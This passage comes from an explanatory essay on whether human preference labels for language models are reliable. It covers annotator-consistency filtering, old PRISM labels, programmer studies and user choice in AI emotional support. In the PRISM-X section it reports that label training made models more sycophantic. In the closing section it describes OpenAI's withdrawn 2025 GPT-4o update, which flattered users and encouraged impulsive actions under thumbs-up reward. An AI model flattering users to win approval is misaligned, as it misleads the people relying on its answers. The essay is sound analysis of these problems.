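| Treats them all as very harmful | 90, 95, 100, 95, 90 | 14 | 0.01 |
| Distinguishes between them | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 800 | 0.65 |

The filter would be more likely to remove the second person, even if they gave the same ratings a year later. It would therefore favour people who condemn a whole theme over people who make distinctions within it.

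In PluriHarms, people with higher ratios did rate prompts as less harmful (r = −0.65), and the averages of the two halves differed by 13.2 points. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency isn't ordinary noise, since it leans towards permissiveness. But careless ratings could also lean that way. If a set of prompts should average 80, someone who picks numbers at random will average about 50 and look permissive. Removing that person would improve the data, but removing someone who makes careful distinctions would bias it, and we can't distinguish the two from the ratio.

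The filter doesn't seem to remove an identifiable social group, because age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the variation in the ratios. The ratios had over four times as much variance between themes as between annotators.

If two equal halves differ by 13.2 points, dropping one half moves the overall average by only 6.6. The paper's appendix lists 17 flipped prompts when the panels came from the more consistent half and 11 when they came from the less consistent half. So changing who is on the panel flips some labels whichever half is left out, probably on prompts where people are split fairly evenly.

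Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering produces better reward models. Neither of their datasets consists of choices between two answers, so the 18.6% isn't an estimate of how many ordinary preference labels are wrong.

For new datasets, they recommend showing each annotator 5% to 8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. On a $5,000 project, repeating 5% would cost about $250. This would measure consistency directly, but 20 repeats per person would be enough to identify only the least reliable annotators.

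### How rating differs from use

Even perfectly consistent labels come from a situation that differs from ordinary use in several ways.

| | Typical rating task | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Assigned, or written for the occasion | Comes from something the person needs |
| Length | One turn | Often a long conversation, or many over months |
| Comparison | Two answers side by side | One answer |
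| Reason for reading | Payment | Wanting the answer |
| Consequences | None | The person may act on the answer |

The last row may matter most for accuracy. A paid rater who picks a confident but wrong answer about tax loses nothing, while someone who files a return based on it may have to pay a penalty. They may also discover the mistake only months later, too late for anyone to record it in a label.

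Some labels come from settings closer to ordinary use, though a task that is more natural in one respect may still be artificial in others. Arena visitors write their own prompts, and Scale AI's SEAL Showdown inserts comparisons into people's existing conversations. The setting can matter a great deal, since refusals lose in Arena while compliance with harmful requests loses in HH-RLHF.

### Old labels after two years

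In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on old labels still produces models that people like. They trained a small Llama model on the PRISM labels from 2023 and invited the original participants back in September 2025. The 530 who took part came from 52 countries. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32% in the meantime.

Each person compared four unnamed models on four subjects. They wrote an opening prompt, chose the best of four answers, and then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them. They also said how much they would pay for each model, though they did not actually pay.

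| Model | Chosen after the first answer | Rating out of 100, compared with the original model | Weekly price, compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM labels and adapted to each person | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on everyone's PRISM labels | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Original Llama model | 22.0% | – | – |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

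Models trained on the old labels still beat the original model, both after one answer and after a conversation, including on emotional wellbeing, a subject the original study didn't cover. This is good evidence that some shared preferences last for years and carry over to longer conversations. Adapting the model to each person added little.

Much of the advantage was associated with length. Each extra 100 characters in the first answer multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. The two trained models wrote about 49 more characters than the original, which would imply odds 1.25 times as high from length alone. The actual odds were 1.31 times as high for the model trained on everyone's labels and 1.46 times as high for the adapted model. The model with a description of the person wrote 44 fewer characters than the original, which would imply odds 0.82 times as high, and the actual figure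 was 0.80. As in earlier studies, the extra characters may have contained useful content.

Training on the labels also made the models more specific, more sycophantic and more likely to act like a friend. With length held fixed, people gave higher ratings to answers with each of these traits. Multiplying the change in each trait by its association with ratings gives about 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for friendliness. These are correlations based on a language model's scores, but they suggest that the models learned a useful trait from the labels, specificity, along with two more doubtful ones. Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects of sycophancy and emotional attachment, which their experiment didn't measure.

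The study showed participants the descriptions of a good AI model that they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, though 47% chose to edit them. This is the closest the study comes to retesting the labels, because nobody judged the old answers again. The 92% may be too high, since the choice blindness experiments show how readily people accept a statement about their own preferences.

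People weren't fully consistent even within a session. They ranked their highest-rated model first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. Their behaviour matched their stated choices less well. They said they preferred the model they spoke to first, or wrote the most to, only 30% to 39% of the time.

The stated choices could still be right despite this low match, because people may write more to a model that misunderstood them, and participants had to talk to all four models anyway. Participants were also still doing a paid task with assigned subjects, so the experiment shows only that labels carry over from one rating task to a longer one.

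### Programmers who disliked a model that saved them time

To find out whether preferences match benefits, researchers need to measure something other than approval. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *The RealHumanEval* by giving 243 programmers 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, while others had a model that either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, except for a GPT-4o group added later.

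| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Chat answers from which people copied code | Helpfulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |

CodeLlama-34b did worst on all three measures of approval, although people finished tasks faster with it than with the smaller CodeLlama-7b. In the chat version, they were 22.8% faster (95% interval 2.8% to 38.7%). Programmers accepted GPT-3.5's suggestions three times as often as CodeLlama-34b's, but the two models saved similar amounts of time.

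Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences don't correlate with performance, which is a strong claim to base on so few models, especially since GPT-3.5 came first on every measure in the table. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be chance (p = 0.19), and so could the time saved by CodeLlama-34b compared with no AI (p = 0.12). No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

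The study suggests why programmers' approval of a model can differ from how much it helps them. Programmers complained that CodeLlama-34b's suggestions ignored the code they had already written, and that its chat answers were slow, taking about 10 seconds compared with 5 for the other models. Irrelevant suggestions are annoying but take only a moment to reject, so a model can annoy people often and still save them time when it gets something right.

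The researchers also checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later, and this measure agreed better with the time savings. Suggestions from CodeLlama-34b remained more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. People sometimes accept a suggestion just to read it properly and then delete it, so keeping a suggestion may be a better sign of its value than accepting it.

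None of these measures is a preference label in the usual sense, because nobody compared two answers side by side. The participants were also mostly students working on short exercises. In a similar experiment, researchers could have programmers vote between two models' answers, then randomly assign each programmer one of the models and time their work.

### Getting the partner they chose

People who use a product have usually chosen it, but participants in an experiment often use whatever the researchers give them. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separated choice from use. In two experiments, people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI model or with another participant, a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, told them which, and let them exchange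 messages for five minutes. Of the 944 people in the final sample, 65% had chosen AI.

Among people who had chosen AI, those who got it were 1.22 points more satisfied than those who got a human. They also rated the conversation higher for empathy and enjoyment, and were more willing to continue. Among people who had chosen a human, those who got AI were 0.52 points more satisfied than those who got a human, but they didn't score significantly higher on empathy, enjoyment or willingness to continue.

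A language model rated the AI's messages as equally empathetic whether or not the person had chosen AI. The conversations may therefore have been much the same, with people responding to them differently. But the researchers randomised the partner and not the choice, so they can't tell whether choosing AI made people like it more or whether AI simply suits the people who choose it.

This matters for any data collected from users. If only the people who choose AI use it, its advantage in satisfaction looks like 1.22 points. If everyone used it, the average advantage would be about 0.98 points (0.65 × 1.22 + 0.35 × 0.52). The 1.22 figure is correct for current users but overstates the benefit to others. A rating task with assigned models has the opposite problem, because it includes people who would never use the product.

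After the conversation, 70.1% of people who had talked to AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that using AI makes people more willing to choose it again. However, 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had chosen AI to begin with, so five minutes with AI raised its share by only about 2 points, while five minutes with a stranger lowered it by about 17. Most of the gap came from people who talked to a human and found them less judgmental than expected.

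A longer study with OpenAI gives clearer evidence that using AI changes preferences. 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal matters rose from 31.6% to 43.2% in the personal group and from 24.9% to 34.4% in the open group. It barely changed in the impersonal group, from 20.2% to 19.0%.

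A label that was accurate at first can therefore become outdated when the person's preference changes. The study relied on what people said they would choose, so it doesn't show whether they actually turned to AI more often.

### Thumbs-up and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Data from ordinary use can mislead too, even though people ask their own questions and have a reason to care about the answers. OpenAI showed this in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

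OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a new reward signal to the model's training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under answers. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and compared their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results.

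OpenAI thinks that the update weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the sycophancy worse. But OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. Nobody outside the company can tell how sycophantic the model would have been without the ratings.

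Thumbs data has its own selection problem because people decide when to press the buttons. Suppose model A satisfies 70% of its users and model B satisfies 60%. Users press a button 2% of the time, except that B's satisfied users are more pleased and press one 4% of the time. If satisfied users press thumbs up and the others press thumbs down, 75% of B's ratings are positive, compared with 70% of A's, even though A satisfies more users.

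| Model | Satisfied users | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,000 | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| B | 6,000 | 240 | 80 | 75% |

B gets the better score although it satisfies fewer people. Other usage records have similar problems. On compar:IA, for instance, slow answers made visitors less likely to ask a second question, so a drop in follow-up questions may reflect an answer's speed rather than its content.

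Assigning models to users at random stops the people who get one model from differing systematically from those who get the other, but it doesn't change what thumbs-up votes measure. If people like flattery when they read it and regret it a week later, even a perfectly randomised test of those votes will favour the flattering model.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if people come to regret flattery, but less if they get used to it, and the 28-day study suggests that regular conversations can change what people want from AI. To check whether a model benefits its users, a developer also needs to measure outcomes that don't depend on approval, such as how long programmers take to write code that passes its tests.
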